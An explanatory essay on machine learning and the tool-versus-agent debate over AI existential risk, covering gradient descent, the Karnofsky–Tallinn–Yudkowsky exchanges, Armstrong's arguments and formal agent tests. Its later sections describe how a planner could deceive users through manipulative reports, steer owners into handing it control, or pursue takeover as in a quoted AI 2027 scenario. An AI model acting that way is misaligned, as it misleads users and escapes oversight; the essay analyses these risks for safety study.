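# Tool AI and general intelligence: when a learning system becomes an existential risk

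## What it means to tune parameters, find features, search and act

Machine learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program improves at a task by adjusting its internal numbers, instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Companies use it to catch spam, recommend films and predict the shapes of proteins. The largest of these systems hold conversations, write software and solve open problems in mathematics, and people disagree sharply about how dangerous they could become. Some think every such system is a tool, and that a program that fits numbers to data can no more threaten humanity than a spreadsheet can. Others think some systems built with the same methods could take control of the future from humans, or end human life.

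The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen firmly holds the tool view. In AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023), he calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". He argues that animals fight to survive because evolution shaped them to, whereas AI is "math – code – computers", which people build, own and control. A remark by the computer scientist Judea Pearl fits the same picture, though he was not talking about danger. In Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), he said that "all the impressive achievements of deep learning amount to just curve fitting". He added that he was very impressed, because nobody had expected curve fitting to solve so many problems.

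Much of the alarm comes from inside the industry. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, and wrote that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander have since debated the risk in public letters. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast from April 2025. In its grimmest ending, which Pinker (2026) quotes in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, an AI far beyond human ability covers the land with factories and solar panels, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way. In *An Open Letter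 to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) calls most such scenarios "preposterous".

Pearl's description of how these systems arise is accurate, but its implications are much less clear. The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand.

### Tuning a parameter

*Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”* (Cotra, 2021) describes machine learning as a search over programs. Someone who plays tic-tac-toe badly and doesn't know the winning strategy can still produce a program that plays well by listing every possible strategy, playing them all against one another, and keeping the one that wins most often. This kind of search needs a space of candidate programs, examples to test them on, a way of scoring them, and a procedure for getting from worse candidates to better ones.

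A very small case has two data points, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and takes as its candidates all the lines y = wx. The number w is a *parameter*, a number inside the model that training adjusts. Each value of w gives a different candidate. To score one, compare its predictions with the data, square each miss and take the average. This is the mean squared error, one common choice of *loss*, the number that training tries to make small:

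L(w) = ½[(w − 2)² + (2w − 4)²] = 2.5(w − 2)²

At w = 0 the model predicts 0 for both points. It misses by 2 and by 4, so the loss is (4 + 16)/2 = 10.

*Gradient descent* improves w by looking at the slope of the loss, which here is 5(w − 2). A negative slope means that raising w will lower the loss. The rule is to move w against the slope by some fraction of it, the step size. With a step size of 0.1:

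| Step | w | Loss | Slope | New w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | −10 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.5 | −5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.625 | −2.5 | 1.75 |

Each step halves the remaining distance to 2, the value at which the line passes through both points. With a step size of 0.2, the model would reach 2 in one step. At 0.4 it would jump between 0 and 4 forever, and at anything larger it would move further from 2 with every step.

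This process isn't worth the trouble for a straight line, since a formula gives the best w directly, as Cotra points out. With billions of parameters, no such formula exists. Changing the parameters at random and keeping whatever helps is impractical because there are far too many directions to try. Training instead uses the gradient, a list of slopes, one per parameter. Each slope shows how the loss changes when that parameter increases slightly and the others stay fixed. Training repeatedly adjusts all the parameters at once, usually using a gradient computed from a small sample of the data.

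### Finding a feature

If a template is too simple, no amount of tuning will make it fit some patterns. For example, a hallway light with a switch at each end is on when exactly one switch is up, a rule logicians call "exclusive or". Suppose the template is a weighted sum, ax₁ + bx₂ + c, where x₁ and x₂ are the switch positions, with 1 for up and 0 for down. With both switches down, the answer must be 0, so c = 0. With only one up, it must be 1, so a = 1 and b = 1. But then with both up the sum is 2, when it should be 0. Gradient descent on squared error can do no better than to set a and b to 0 and c to ½, which gives ½ every time.

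One extra quantity repairs this. Let h be 1 when both switches are up and 0 otherwise. Then x₁ + x₂ − 2h is right in all four cases:

| x₁ | x₂ | Light | h | x₁ + x₂ − 2h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The quantity h is a *feature*, a property of the input that a model detects and uses. A programmer could supply it by hand, but a *neural network* can also learn it through training, because its template has room for such quantities. The network forms a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple nonlinear function (a common one replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone), and uses the result as an input to the next round of sums. These intermediate results are called *hidden neurons*. A hidden neuron that computes x₁ + x₂ − 1 and then replaces negatives with zero gives exactly h. Gradient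 descent can find weights that do this from the four rows of the table, though it can get stuck if the starting values are unlucky. The network contains only numbers, and "both are up" is a human description of what this neuron computes.

Cotra draws a network with three inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs. It has ten weights, which are parameters that multiply the inputs to each neuron. Large networks repeat this pattern through many layers, so later features build on earlier ones. An image classifier might detect edges first, then textures, then wheels, then bicycles.

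Networks can also learn from text once it is converted to numbers. Cotra's simplest scheme is a list with 77 positions, one for each lower-case and capital letter, each digit, 14 punctuation marks and the space. Practical schemes add positions for common words and fragments of words. A *language model* is a network that predicts the next piece of a text. It gives a probability to every possible next piece, and the loss is high when it gave a low probability to the piece that came next. The loss does not directly measure grammar, facts or arithmetic. But a passage in which somebody puts two trophies on a table and then adds another will continue with "three", and a network with a feature that tracks the count will predict that word better than one without.

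### Searching for a plan

A map has four places on it. One road leads from Home to A and another from Home to B. A and B each have a single road onward to the Station.

| Route | First road | Second road | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home – A – Station | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Home – B – Station | 4 | 1 | 5 |

A program that always takes the cheapest next road will go to A and pay a total of 7. To find the better route, it has to follow both routes to the end and compare their totals. Generating several candidates, scoring them, and choosing among them is called *search*. Search is called *planning* when the candidates are sequences of actions and the scoring depends on predicting what each action leads to. Here the program gets its predictions from the map and tunes no parameters.

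The number of routes a search must compare grows quickly with their length. If every junction has ten roads out and a route passes through ten junctions, there are ten billion routes. Practical programs therefore drop hopeless branches early, or stop partway and estimate how promising the position is. Training can supply that estimate, as it does in many chess engines, so a single system may well use both training and search.

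Fitting can also stand in for search. Suppose somebody trains a network on thousands of solved trips across this map. Given the Station as the destination, it outputs "via B", possibly without comparing any routes. Its output alone doesn't distinguish it from the program that searches. Then a new road reduces the second leg from A from 5 to 1, which brings the total for the route through A to 3. A program that compares routes switches to A as soon as someone updates its map, while the network that stored the old answer keeps outputting B until someone retrains it. The difference matters in practice because search can handle situations that no training example covered, provided that its picture of the world is right.

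"Search" can describe how a system is trained or what it does when it runs. Training is a search in Cotra's sense, for good parameters, and that search ends when training ends. A finished system may or may not also search when it runs. The route planner does, because programmers wrote the search into it. Researchers have had to settle by experiment whether training can produce something similar inside a network without anyone writing it.

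### Three questions behind "just a tool"

When people call an AI system "just a tool", they may mean that it only fits patterns and never weighs up plans, that it does one job, or that it gives advice and leaves a person to act on it. The last meaning is close to the definition that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed for the term. Familiar systems have these properties in most of the possible combinations.

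| System | Does it fit or search? | How broad is it? | Does it act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Fits | One task | A little: it moves mail to a folder |
| Protein-structure predictor | Fits | One scientific problem | No: it returns a predicted shape |
| Route planner | Searches a map | One task | No: the driver drives |
| Chess engine | Searches, often with a fitted estimate of each position | One game | It makes moves in a match and only suggests them in analysis |
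| Thermostat | Neither: it follows a fixed rule | One quantity | Yes: it switches the heating |
| Chatbot | Fits; may also write out and compare options before it answers | Very broad | Mostly no: it replies, and people decide |
| Coding agent | Fits; also tries changes, runs tests and keeps what works | Broad, strongest in software | Yes: it edits files and runs commands |

Some of these entries are judgement calls, and a chatbot with permission to send email belongs a row lower. But no single column predicts the others. The thermostat acts all day without a human in the loop, yet nobody worries about it, because it neither learns nor plans and can affect only the heating. A chess engine plans better than any human, but only on a chessboard. The chatbot and the coding agent may contain the same network with the same parameters, and differ only in what the developer has connected it to.

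Pinker and Alexander disagree most directly about breadth. Pinker, quoted in Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), holds that any intelligent system is a mechanism good at some problems and not at others. Alexander answers that the models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in those skills. The table assumes only that the chatbot is much broader than the spam filter, and leaves aside how to measure breadth.

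### What the training method leaves open

Both a spam filter and a frontier model, one of the most capable systems of its day, can be accurately described as "only tuning parameters". Developers of both choose a template and a loss, then adjust the template's parameters until the loss is low. The later stages of training a frontier model often use reinforcement learning, which also adjusts parameters, strengthening whatever behaviour earned a reward. So the description alone isn't enough to work out what either system can do.

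The history of OpenAI's language models supports the same point. Alexander recalls a 2022 debate in which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus noted that GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed at simple sums, including the one about the trophies. GPT-4 got that one right. By October 2026, Alexander writes, an internal OpenAI model just beyond GPT-6 had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. "It only tunes parameters" applied to every model in the series, yet their abilities grew from failing to add one and two to solving a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. GPT-2's limits therefore did not come from the fact that training had tuned its parameters.

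A mathematical theorem shows that a large enough neural network, given the right weights, can represent virtually any function from one list of numbers to another. Hardly any behaviour is therefore out of reach in principle. But the theorem is no argument for alarm, because it guarantees only that suitable weights exist. Cotra notes that the network for some task might need a computer the size of Saturn, or that gradient descent might have almost no chance of finding the right weights. Which behaviours training can produce at an affordable cost is an empirical question.

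Pearl meant a more specific limit than the phrase "curve fitting" conveys. He told Quanta Magazine that associations alone cannot answer questions about interventions, such as what would happen if a government banned cigarettes, and he called this "a mathematical fact, not opinion". That fact applies to a system that has only passively observed data and no causal assumptions. A system that can run experiments and observe the results has a different kind of evidence, and so, to some extent, does a system trained on text that includes millions of reports of other people's experiments. Pearl's test for the next stage was a robot scientist that would plan experiments and find new answers to open scientific questions. The Navier–Stokes result meets part of that test, in a field that doesn't require experiments.

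Pinker's best argument on this point is that any intelligent system, however its makers built it, can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. This seems right, and it is a reason to doubt stories in which a machine works everything out by deduction alone. But people learn under the same constraint, so it doesn't show that the limit falls at or below human ability. Alexander grants that improvement will level off eventually, and says only that nobody has a compelling reason to put the ceiling in any particular place.

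Andreessen's remaining point, about evolution, does not depend on parameters. A system might be extremely able and still have no drive to survive or to take anything from anyone. The arithmetic of training does not settle whether capable planners would try to do these things anyway, as means to other goals. This is probably the deepest disagreement in the dispute.

### Existential risk and ordinary harm

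The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition of an existential risk in *Existential Risks* (2002), as one where a bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail" its potential. Bostrom contrasts this with global risks that are endurable, such as a world war with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, because humanity could eventually recover from them. He adds that endurable doesn't mean acceptable, since many of the individuals and peoples caught up in such events would not survive.

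Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, rejects defining existential catastrophe as human extinction, partly because humanity will die out some day whatever anyone does, if only through the heat death of the universe. Extinction would be catastrophic if it came early. The definition is also too narrow if Bostrom is right to include lost potential, because a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would then count even if it killed no one.

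Permanence and scope make a risk existential, and a large number of victims is not enough. A coding agent that wipes a hospital's records, possibly killing patients, does ordinary harm, and so does a gang that clones voices to rob pensioners. An AI-assisted attack that killed a million people would be among the worst crimes in history, but it would still be endurable in Bostrom's sense if the rest of the world recovered.

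Several sceptics about extinction worry about this kind of harm. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, argues that AI is already doing damage and that constant talk of the end of the world has made matters worse. Franzen is less afraid of AI killing everyone than of some people using it to oppress and kill others. Such oppression would be endurable if it ended with the oppressor's death, but not if AI made it permanent, which could happen without any machine escaping human control.

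These distinctions make it easier to interpret the percentages people give for existential risk from AI, none of which has been measured. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed the 10–20% estimate of Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work that led to modern AI, as "not grounded on science". Scribner (2026) reports in *Enough predictions* that Hinton had called such figures a "wild guess" a month earlier, so the two men disagree less about the evidence than the exchange suggests. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, thinks that arguing over the numbers concedes too much, because it lets the people who build the systems set the terms of the debate.

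The numbers also refer to different events. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is for human extinction within ten years. Alexander's, which Pinker gives as between one in five and one in three, is for extinction by AI, with no date given. Hinton's 10–20%, as Scribner reports it, is for the collapse of society. Under Bostrom's definition, a collapse would not be existential if the survivors' descendants could rebuild.

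## Tools and agents: Karnofsky's proposal and the replies to it

The Singularity Institute, a non-profit now called MIRI, worked on how to give a future superhuman AI goals compatible with human welfare. It called an AI with such goals "Friendly". In *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky (2012) criticized the institute for assuming, with almost no argument, that any powerful general AI would be an agent. He thought nearly all existing software worked as a tool. In his view, a general AI that worked the same way would be extremely useful and far safer, and could help to solve the Friendliness problem.

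### Google Maps as the model

Karnofsky's example is Google Maps, which scores several routes on things like distance and traffic and displays the best one. A user who doesn't like the route can change the settings or ignore it. The program doesn't act to maximise anything in the world, so it has no reason to trick the user into taking its route.

Karnofsky describes the difference as two sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. An agent then executes A. A tool instead summarises the calculation for the user, including what A is, what it would probably cause along the way, and which other actions would also produce a high P.

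A more detailed version comes from a phone call and a series of emails with the programmer Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), Karnofsky sketches the program in pseudocode, which amounts to this:

1. Turn the user's request into a scoring rule, U.
2. For every possible action a, compute predict(a, D), the outcome to expect from a given the fixed data D.
3. Keep the action a* whose outcome has the highest U.
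4. Run report(a*).

An agent would have execute(a*) as its last line. On the earlier map, where the route to the Station totals 7 through A and 5 through B, the tool displays both totals and recommends B. The agent, a self-driving car, sets off towards B. Karnofsky thought only the prediction function would need abilities beyond those of existing people and computers. He expected researchers to work out how human brains turn data into predictions, then run the same method on better hardware.

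People had already discussed AI that only answers questions, which they called an *oracle*. Tallinn relayed a classification from a book that Nick Bostrom was then writing, in which oracles answer questions, genies fulfil wishes, and sovereigns have an open-ended mandate to act in the world. Karnofsky at first accepted that his system was a form of oracle. By 2012 he distinguished the two, because the oracles he had read about were themselves agents. Some were hostile agents kept in a box, and others had carefully designed goals that made them "wish" to answer helpfully. His tool would have no wishes, so it would not need a box. Bostrom's finished book, *Superintelligence* (2014), discusses tools alongside the other three types. It warns that a powerful enough search could return a solution nobody intended, or start making plans for running the search itself, such as getting more hardware.

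Karnofsky never claimed that a general tool would be harmless. He told Tallinn it would be "an enormously dangerous entity", since it would serve any goal its owner had, and he worried about somebody using it to take over the world. His claim was that the danger would come from the user and not from the program. That claim needs four premises:

- A program can score its options without carrying any of them out.
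- Programmers can replace the step that acts with a step that reports.
- A system that only reports has no motive to deceive.
- People can judge the report well enough to reject a bad plan.

### Scoring without acting

A route planner can compare two roads without moving a car. Karnofsky suspected that all intelligence works this way, since considering and scoring options come before acting, though he said he was not highly confident.

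Tallinn worried most about the prediction function, which he thought hid all the difficult problems. He asked what the system would do with a hard question, such as whether P equals NP, a famous problem about what computers can solve quickly. It might need more data or computing power, and getting either is an action. In the phone call, he imagined a machine converting the whole planet into computer hardware to find the answer.

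Karnofsky replied that a prediction function is just a formula that takes an action and some data, D, and returns a forecast, and that people also forecast the results of actions without performing them. On data collection, he replied that a tool treats D as fixed. If more data would help, the tool can report what to collect and why. Its makers could later let it collect some kinds of data unsupervised, after human review had shown that this worked as intended.

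This seems right for any question that existing data can answer. But if Pinker is correct that every intelligent system has to learn about the world through observation and experiment, a tool that never acts can answer other questions only as fast as people run experiments for it. Users in a hurry will want to skip the reviews. Karnofsky's remedy of loosening control one step at a time could turn the tool into an agent, even if every step looked safe at the time.

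Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute criticized a different part of the loop. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky (2012) points out that no useful planner tries "every possible action". He notes that even Google Maps doesn't check all possible routes. If he were designing it, he would start with A*, a standard method that uses estimates of the remaining distance to decide which routes to explore first. Faster versions give up the guarantee of finding the best route. The answer then depends on the search method as well as the scoring rule, so knowing what the user asked for isn't enough to predict what kind of plan the program will produce.

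His example is the Rubik's cube. Anyone can predict exactly what a sequence of turns will do to a cube, but finding short solutions was still very hard. By his account, it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce an algorithm that solves every position in 20 or fewer. People could not do this with the brain's planning ability alone. They had to study the structure of the puzzle, invent a new method, and run it on computers. A planner that beats humanity at such problems must therefore be able to do original computer science and write its own code, which makes Karnofsky's picture of a human prediction method on faster hardware look too simple.

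This means that "calculate" may describe a long research project in which the system chooses what to investigate and which programs to run. A commenter on Yudkowsky's reply thought such a system would be much more effective, and potentially much riskier, than a chess program with a fixed search. Scoring and acting may still be separable, because a program can write and test code on an isolated machine.

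One thing such a system could investigate is how to improve itself. Karnofsky had three answers to this:

- Self-improving algorithms sound powerful, but had not led to many "explosions" in software so far.
- Developers could run a tool through a fixed number of rounds of improvement, then stop and have a better tool.
- Software able to improve its own general intelligence would probably already be a strong general AI, so its owners could use it as a tool first.

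Tallinn found the last of these unconvincing. He thought a developer with a new general AI would see improving its code as the easiest gain available, since software teams always want more programming talent. Karnofsky thought the owner would go straight for medical advances or superweapons. They disagreed about how people would behave, and by the end of the emails they had largely stopped trying to settle this by argument. Tallinn gave a chance of under 10%, and probably under 1%, that the first general AI would be a tool, have no side effects, and never help to create a different kind of AI. He summarized Karnofsky's estimate as above 99%, which Karnofsky said wasn't exactly his position but might be close enough.

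### Replacing the action with a report

Replacing "execute" with "report" in the pseudocode changes one word, and changing it back is just as easy. Tallinn asked whether it would be trivial to add a "master" program that repeatedly queried the tool for the best action and carried out every answer. In his example, the program queried the tool for which packets of data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky answered, "Probably though not definitely."

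The premise is therefore true of the software, but it guarantees very little about what people will do with it. Karnofsky replies that anyone who rushes to release an agent to gain power is already ignoring conventional wisdom about safety and is unlikely to stop for a theory of Friendliness. He argues that the right response would be security measures to prevent people from launching unsafe agents. This is a good argument against the Singularity Institute's strategy, but it gives no reason to expect general AI to stay a tool.

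Karnofsky thought practically all software could run as a tool and usually did. Yudkowsky thinks most software doesn't run this way. A computer reallocates its memory without user approval, a car adjusts its fuel mix, a factory robot moves its arm, and a trading program places orders within microseconds. People notice the programs that give advice, but most code runs without human input because that input costs too much or adds too little. The essayist Gwern makes the economic version of this case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that tools will be less intelligent and less valuable than agents.

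### How a report could deceive without a motive

Karnofsky considers it a category error to say that a tool "wants" something. A tool may misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but he sees no reason to expect deliberate deception. Yudkowsky's best objection is that if a program selects words by their effect on the reader, its report can mislead without the program having anything like a human motive.

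Suppose that the route planner shows the true costs, 5 through B and 7 through A, and that 80% of drivers follow its advice. The average cost of a trip is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 7 = 5.4. Now suppose the program can choose among several messages and scores each one by the average cost it predicts for drivers who read it. One message falsely says that the road to A has flooded. Everyone who reads it drives through B, and the average falls to 5. The program chooses the false message because the scoring rule counts only trip costs.

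A program that prints its figures in a fixed format doesn't have this problem, but a fixed format may not be enough for a general planner. Yudkowsky finds four "magical" components in the pseudocode, meaning parts that nobody has explained how to build: one that understands what the user wants, a model of the world, a way to find good plans without trying them all, and a way to explain the result. Explaining the result is harder than it looks. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and the user asks why, the true answer is a tree of billions of continuations. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, no human can check by reasoning alone that the protein will fold as predicted.

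The natural fix is to require plans that the user can understand. A program can meet that requirement only by measuring understanding somehow. The direct way is to model what the user will believe after reading each explanation, compare those beliefs with the facts, and choose the explanation that scores best. The system then has an objective about the user's beliefs. "Just make suggestions", he writes, "is, in the end, just more English", and the danger appears when somebody translates that English into mathematics.

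Yudkowsky adapts an example from a commenter. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that death is near and unavoidable, and that the report is 99.999% reliable. The patient commits suicide, so the disease is gone, the cure cost nothing, and the forecast was correct. (Self-fulfilling predictions are a wider problem and can arise without any planning.) Scoring reports by their outcomes instead of their accuracy permits useful lies. Scoring them by how happy the patient becomes favours persuading the patient to take drugs. Yudkowsky argues that each obvious scoring rule has a gap, and that finding the gaps takes the same skills as designing a safe agent. He does not say that any one of these failures is certain.

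Commenters defended Karnofsky by pointing to tools that need no model of their user. An image classifier takes in a picture and returns a label, and the person reading the label plays no part in the computation. Another commenter proposed a mathematics machine that receives a set of axioms and a statement to prove, scores itself only on speed, and returns to its initial state after every problem. It would know nothing about people that it could use to manipulate them. Someone replied that the machine's usefulness would depend on how much it knew about the outside world, and that a system with enough knowledge about humans could become dangerous.

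The defence works for those systems and gives a better version of the premise: a reporting system has no incentive to deceive if neither its design nor its training scores reports by what readers then think or do. Route planners meet this condition, but a chatbot may not, because a developer who rewards answers that people like is scoring them by the reader's reaction.

### Judging the plan

Even if the tool's report is honest, somebody still has to read it and decide what to do. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, thought Karnofsky had underestimated how hard this would be. Armstrong (2012), in *Tools versus agents*, imagines asking a superintelligent tool to prevent human suffering. An agent might kill everyone, since dead people don't suffer, while a tool would list that plan next to one that cures all diseases, and people would choose the cure. But the list would be very long,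 and few entries would be so easy to understand. A realistic plan would consist of specific steps, such as running an algorithm, funding a laboratory and emailing a politician.

People would therefore depend on the summary, which needs its own quality criteria. If the criterion is that future humans would agree with the summary, a plan could score well by altering those humans until they agreed. Armstrong concludes that the summary criteria take the place of the Friendly goal that the tool was supposed to make unnecessary. People also can't choose the criteria by comparing sample summaries, because they don't know what the summaries leave out. They can practise on toy problems and spot-check summaries, which he considers better than nothing but weak as a security measure.

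He grants that a tool has one advantage over an agent, since people may stop partway through a harmful plan. Suppose a plan begins by killing Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude. An agent could carry it out, but people following a tool's instructions would get suspicious after the first two deaths, if not before. However, if the tool scores plans partly on whether people will finish them, it will favour plans that nobody wants to stop until it is too late. A commenter was more hopeful, arguing that plans people must accept may be more reasonable, since people won't approve "kill all humans". Both effects seem possible, and which one dominates would depend on how well people can tell whether an attractive plan is good.

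Karnofsky's answer was to rely on testing. In a comment on Yudkowsky's reply, he suggested trying the idea on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent, which no real computer could run in full. Programmers would have an approximation of AIXI compute its best plan, print the plan by a fixed method, and answer questions about the consequences. If the plan looked destructive, they would adjust the goal and run the program again. Once a plan looked safe, they would carry it out by other means, and they would automate more only after many good results.

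Yudkowsky replied that AIXI is a bad fit for this. It predicts its own future inputs by combining an enormous number of programs, each of which may represent the world in a different way. Its designers can ask for a particular pattern of inputs, but they have no place in AIXI to express a goal about the outside world. AIXI also has no readable picture of the world to print. Even asking about a plan's "effects" is difficult, because every plan has countless effects and people care about only some of them. If two plans would both rescue a grandmother from a burning house but one would destroy her music collection, the system has to identify that loss as worth mentioning.

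Karnofsky conceded that these problems sounded hard but observed that ordinary software had repeatedly solved them. Nobody could follow a dump of Google Maps' calculations, but its display lets people understand and check the result. Yudkowsky answered with the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like. It blended 107 algorithms, and he doubted that anyone could work out why it made a particular recommendation. Karnofsky suspected that its builders had good ways to do this, though neither he nor Yudkowsky had checked.

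The premise probably holds for some questions and fails for others. A computer can verify a formal proof line by line, no matter how strange the system that found it. Researchers can make a protein and see how it folds. There is no such test for a twenty-year economic strategy, and if the strategy is wrong, people may find out only after following it.

### When the best plan is to let the tool act

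Armstrong (2014), in *Tools want to become agents*, makes a shorter argument that doesn't depend on a misleading summary. It starts with a tool that must find the best realistic plan for some goal using its owner's resources. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be smarter and faster than anything else the owner has, so a plan that uses it fully will usually beat one that doesn't. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is "turn me into an agent AI with that goal". The plan need not say so openly. It might turn the tool into an agent as a side effect, or get the owner to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

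On the small map, this means adding a third option, which is to let the program drive and change course as traffic changes, at a cost of 4. A search will recommend this option over the route through B, which has a cost of 5, unless it considers only roads. The conclusion therefore depends on the list of options, and a general planner's list is hard to limit in advance.

Commenters said that an instruction could include a stopping point. Someone who tells a tool to make a million paperclips *and stop* has not asked for an agent that makes paperclips forever. Armstrong answered that stopping the calculation does not limit what the plan does afterwards. A tool can suggest one plan and stop as instructed, even if that plan turns it into an agent. Another commenter objected that Google Maps doesn't give the route to Timbuktu when someone asks the way to Tunbridge Wells. Armstrong granted that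 his case was clear only in a toy example, and that the real question was how far it applied outside one.

His title is stronger than his argument supports. If the tool reports honestly, the owner sees a recommendation to hand over control and can refuse it. The argument does show that refusing will often slow the owner down, because the advice may be correct that letting the system act would achieve the goal sooner.

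### Karnofsky changes his mind

Karnofsky (2016) announced in September of that year that he had changed his view of the risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy's longer account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, explains why he gave the tool argument less weight. In 2012 he had believed that relevant experts probably had strong reasons for ignoring the Singularity Institute, and had guessed that the distinction between tools and agents was one of them. He then met more people who worked in machine learning and watched the field respond to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He didn't see any researchers using arguments like his, so he came to think the distinction was less likely to be important at all.

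He also had technical reasons. Reinforcement learning seemed to make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. Reinforcement learning and deep learning, which trains networks with many layers, seemed to make it extremely hard to see why a system gave a particular answer. In 2012 he had thought both possibilities unlikely. He still thought the tool approach had some potential, but saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible.

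The technical reasons are the stronger ones. Researchers' failure to make an argument is weak evidence against it, especially since Karnofsky had also concluded that most of them had given the subject little thought. But the loss of transparency directly weakens his original case, which relied on people being able to inspect the program's reasoning.

In April 2023, the LessWrong post *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* asked how the two sides' forecasts had turned out. Neither side had described what developers later built. Chatbots came to handle a very wide range of tasks while mostly just replying to people, which is closer to Karnofsky's picture than to the institute's. Developers then connected similar networks to files, browsers and command lines, much as Tallinn had expected someone to do with a "master" program.

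### Two exact tests for an agent

Participants in the debate assumed that people could recognise an agent when they saw one. But Karnofsky noted that somebody could fit a goal to any set of actions, including those of Google Maps. Two groups that included researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, later proposed exact tests for whether a system is an agent.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people explain some things mechanically and others by beliefs and desires. They compare two descriptions of a system. A *device* description gives a rule from inputs to outputs, such as "turn right at a wall". An *agent* description gives a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. Starting with even odds, the probability that a system is an agent is

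P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the probability that the agent descriptions, taken together, give to the observed behaviour, and M_d is the same for the device descriptions. In the most general version of the test, a device description ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves its weight. A long list of special cases has to earn its length by predicting better.

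They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The balloons were the possible goals, and the possible devices were rules that depended only on the square ahead and the last move. The scores below are negative logarithms of the probability that each kind of description gave to the path, so lower is better.

| Path | Device score | Agent score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
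| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Follows the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

For the direct path to the magenta balloon, the difference is 6.85, so the odds of an agent are e^6.85, or about 940, to 1. The clumsy path to the blue balloon also counts as an agent's, because a balloon that far away is hard to reach by accident.

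By this test a thermostat is on the borderline, since "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is clearly an agent even without its search, because its mechanical description is mostly a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win at go" is very short. A route planner on a large map also looks like an agent, because "find the quickest route" is far shorter than a table of every answer. Karnofsky's standard example of a tool would therefore not count as one, because the test measures how well a goal explains the outputs, not whether the outputs do anything.

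*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) criticises this approach for looking only at what a system actually does. For example, a rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly blocks the water as well as any agent could. The paper instead defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. The rock does not qualify, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

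Their example is a mouse standing on ice in the middle of three squares. It moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Choosing right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left finds it with probability 0.30. If an experimenter changes the 0.9 to 0.1, these two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will choose left. It should also choose left if the 0.9 stays the same but the probability of slipping rises to 0.75.

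The full test has another condition, which matters for tools: the experimenter cuts the connection between the system's output and everything that output affects. A real decision-maker then stops adapting, because its output no longer has any effect. If the output keeps changing, it was not changing for the sake of its effects.

A route planner fails this condition, so it isn't an agent, as Karnofsky held. When road data change, it calculates and outputs a new route, even with the screen unplugged. The version that chooses messages by their effect on drivers meets the condition. If drivers began doing the opposite of what they read, it would change its messages, and if nobody could read them, it would have no basis for choosing between them. The test separates an honest display from a manipulative one more clearly than either side did in 2012.

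Kenton and colleagues say that whether a thermostat is an agent depends on what counts as part of the system. An existing thermostat is not an agent, because it would behave the same way if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, they say that the training process in reinforcement learning is an agent, but the policy it produces generally isn't, because the policy is frozen after training and can't adapt.

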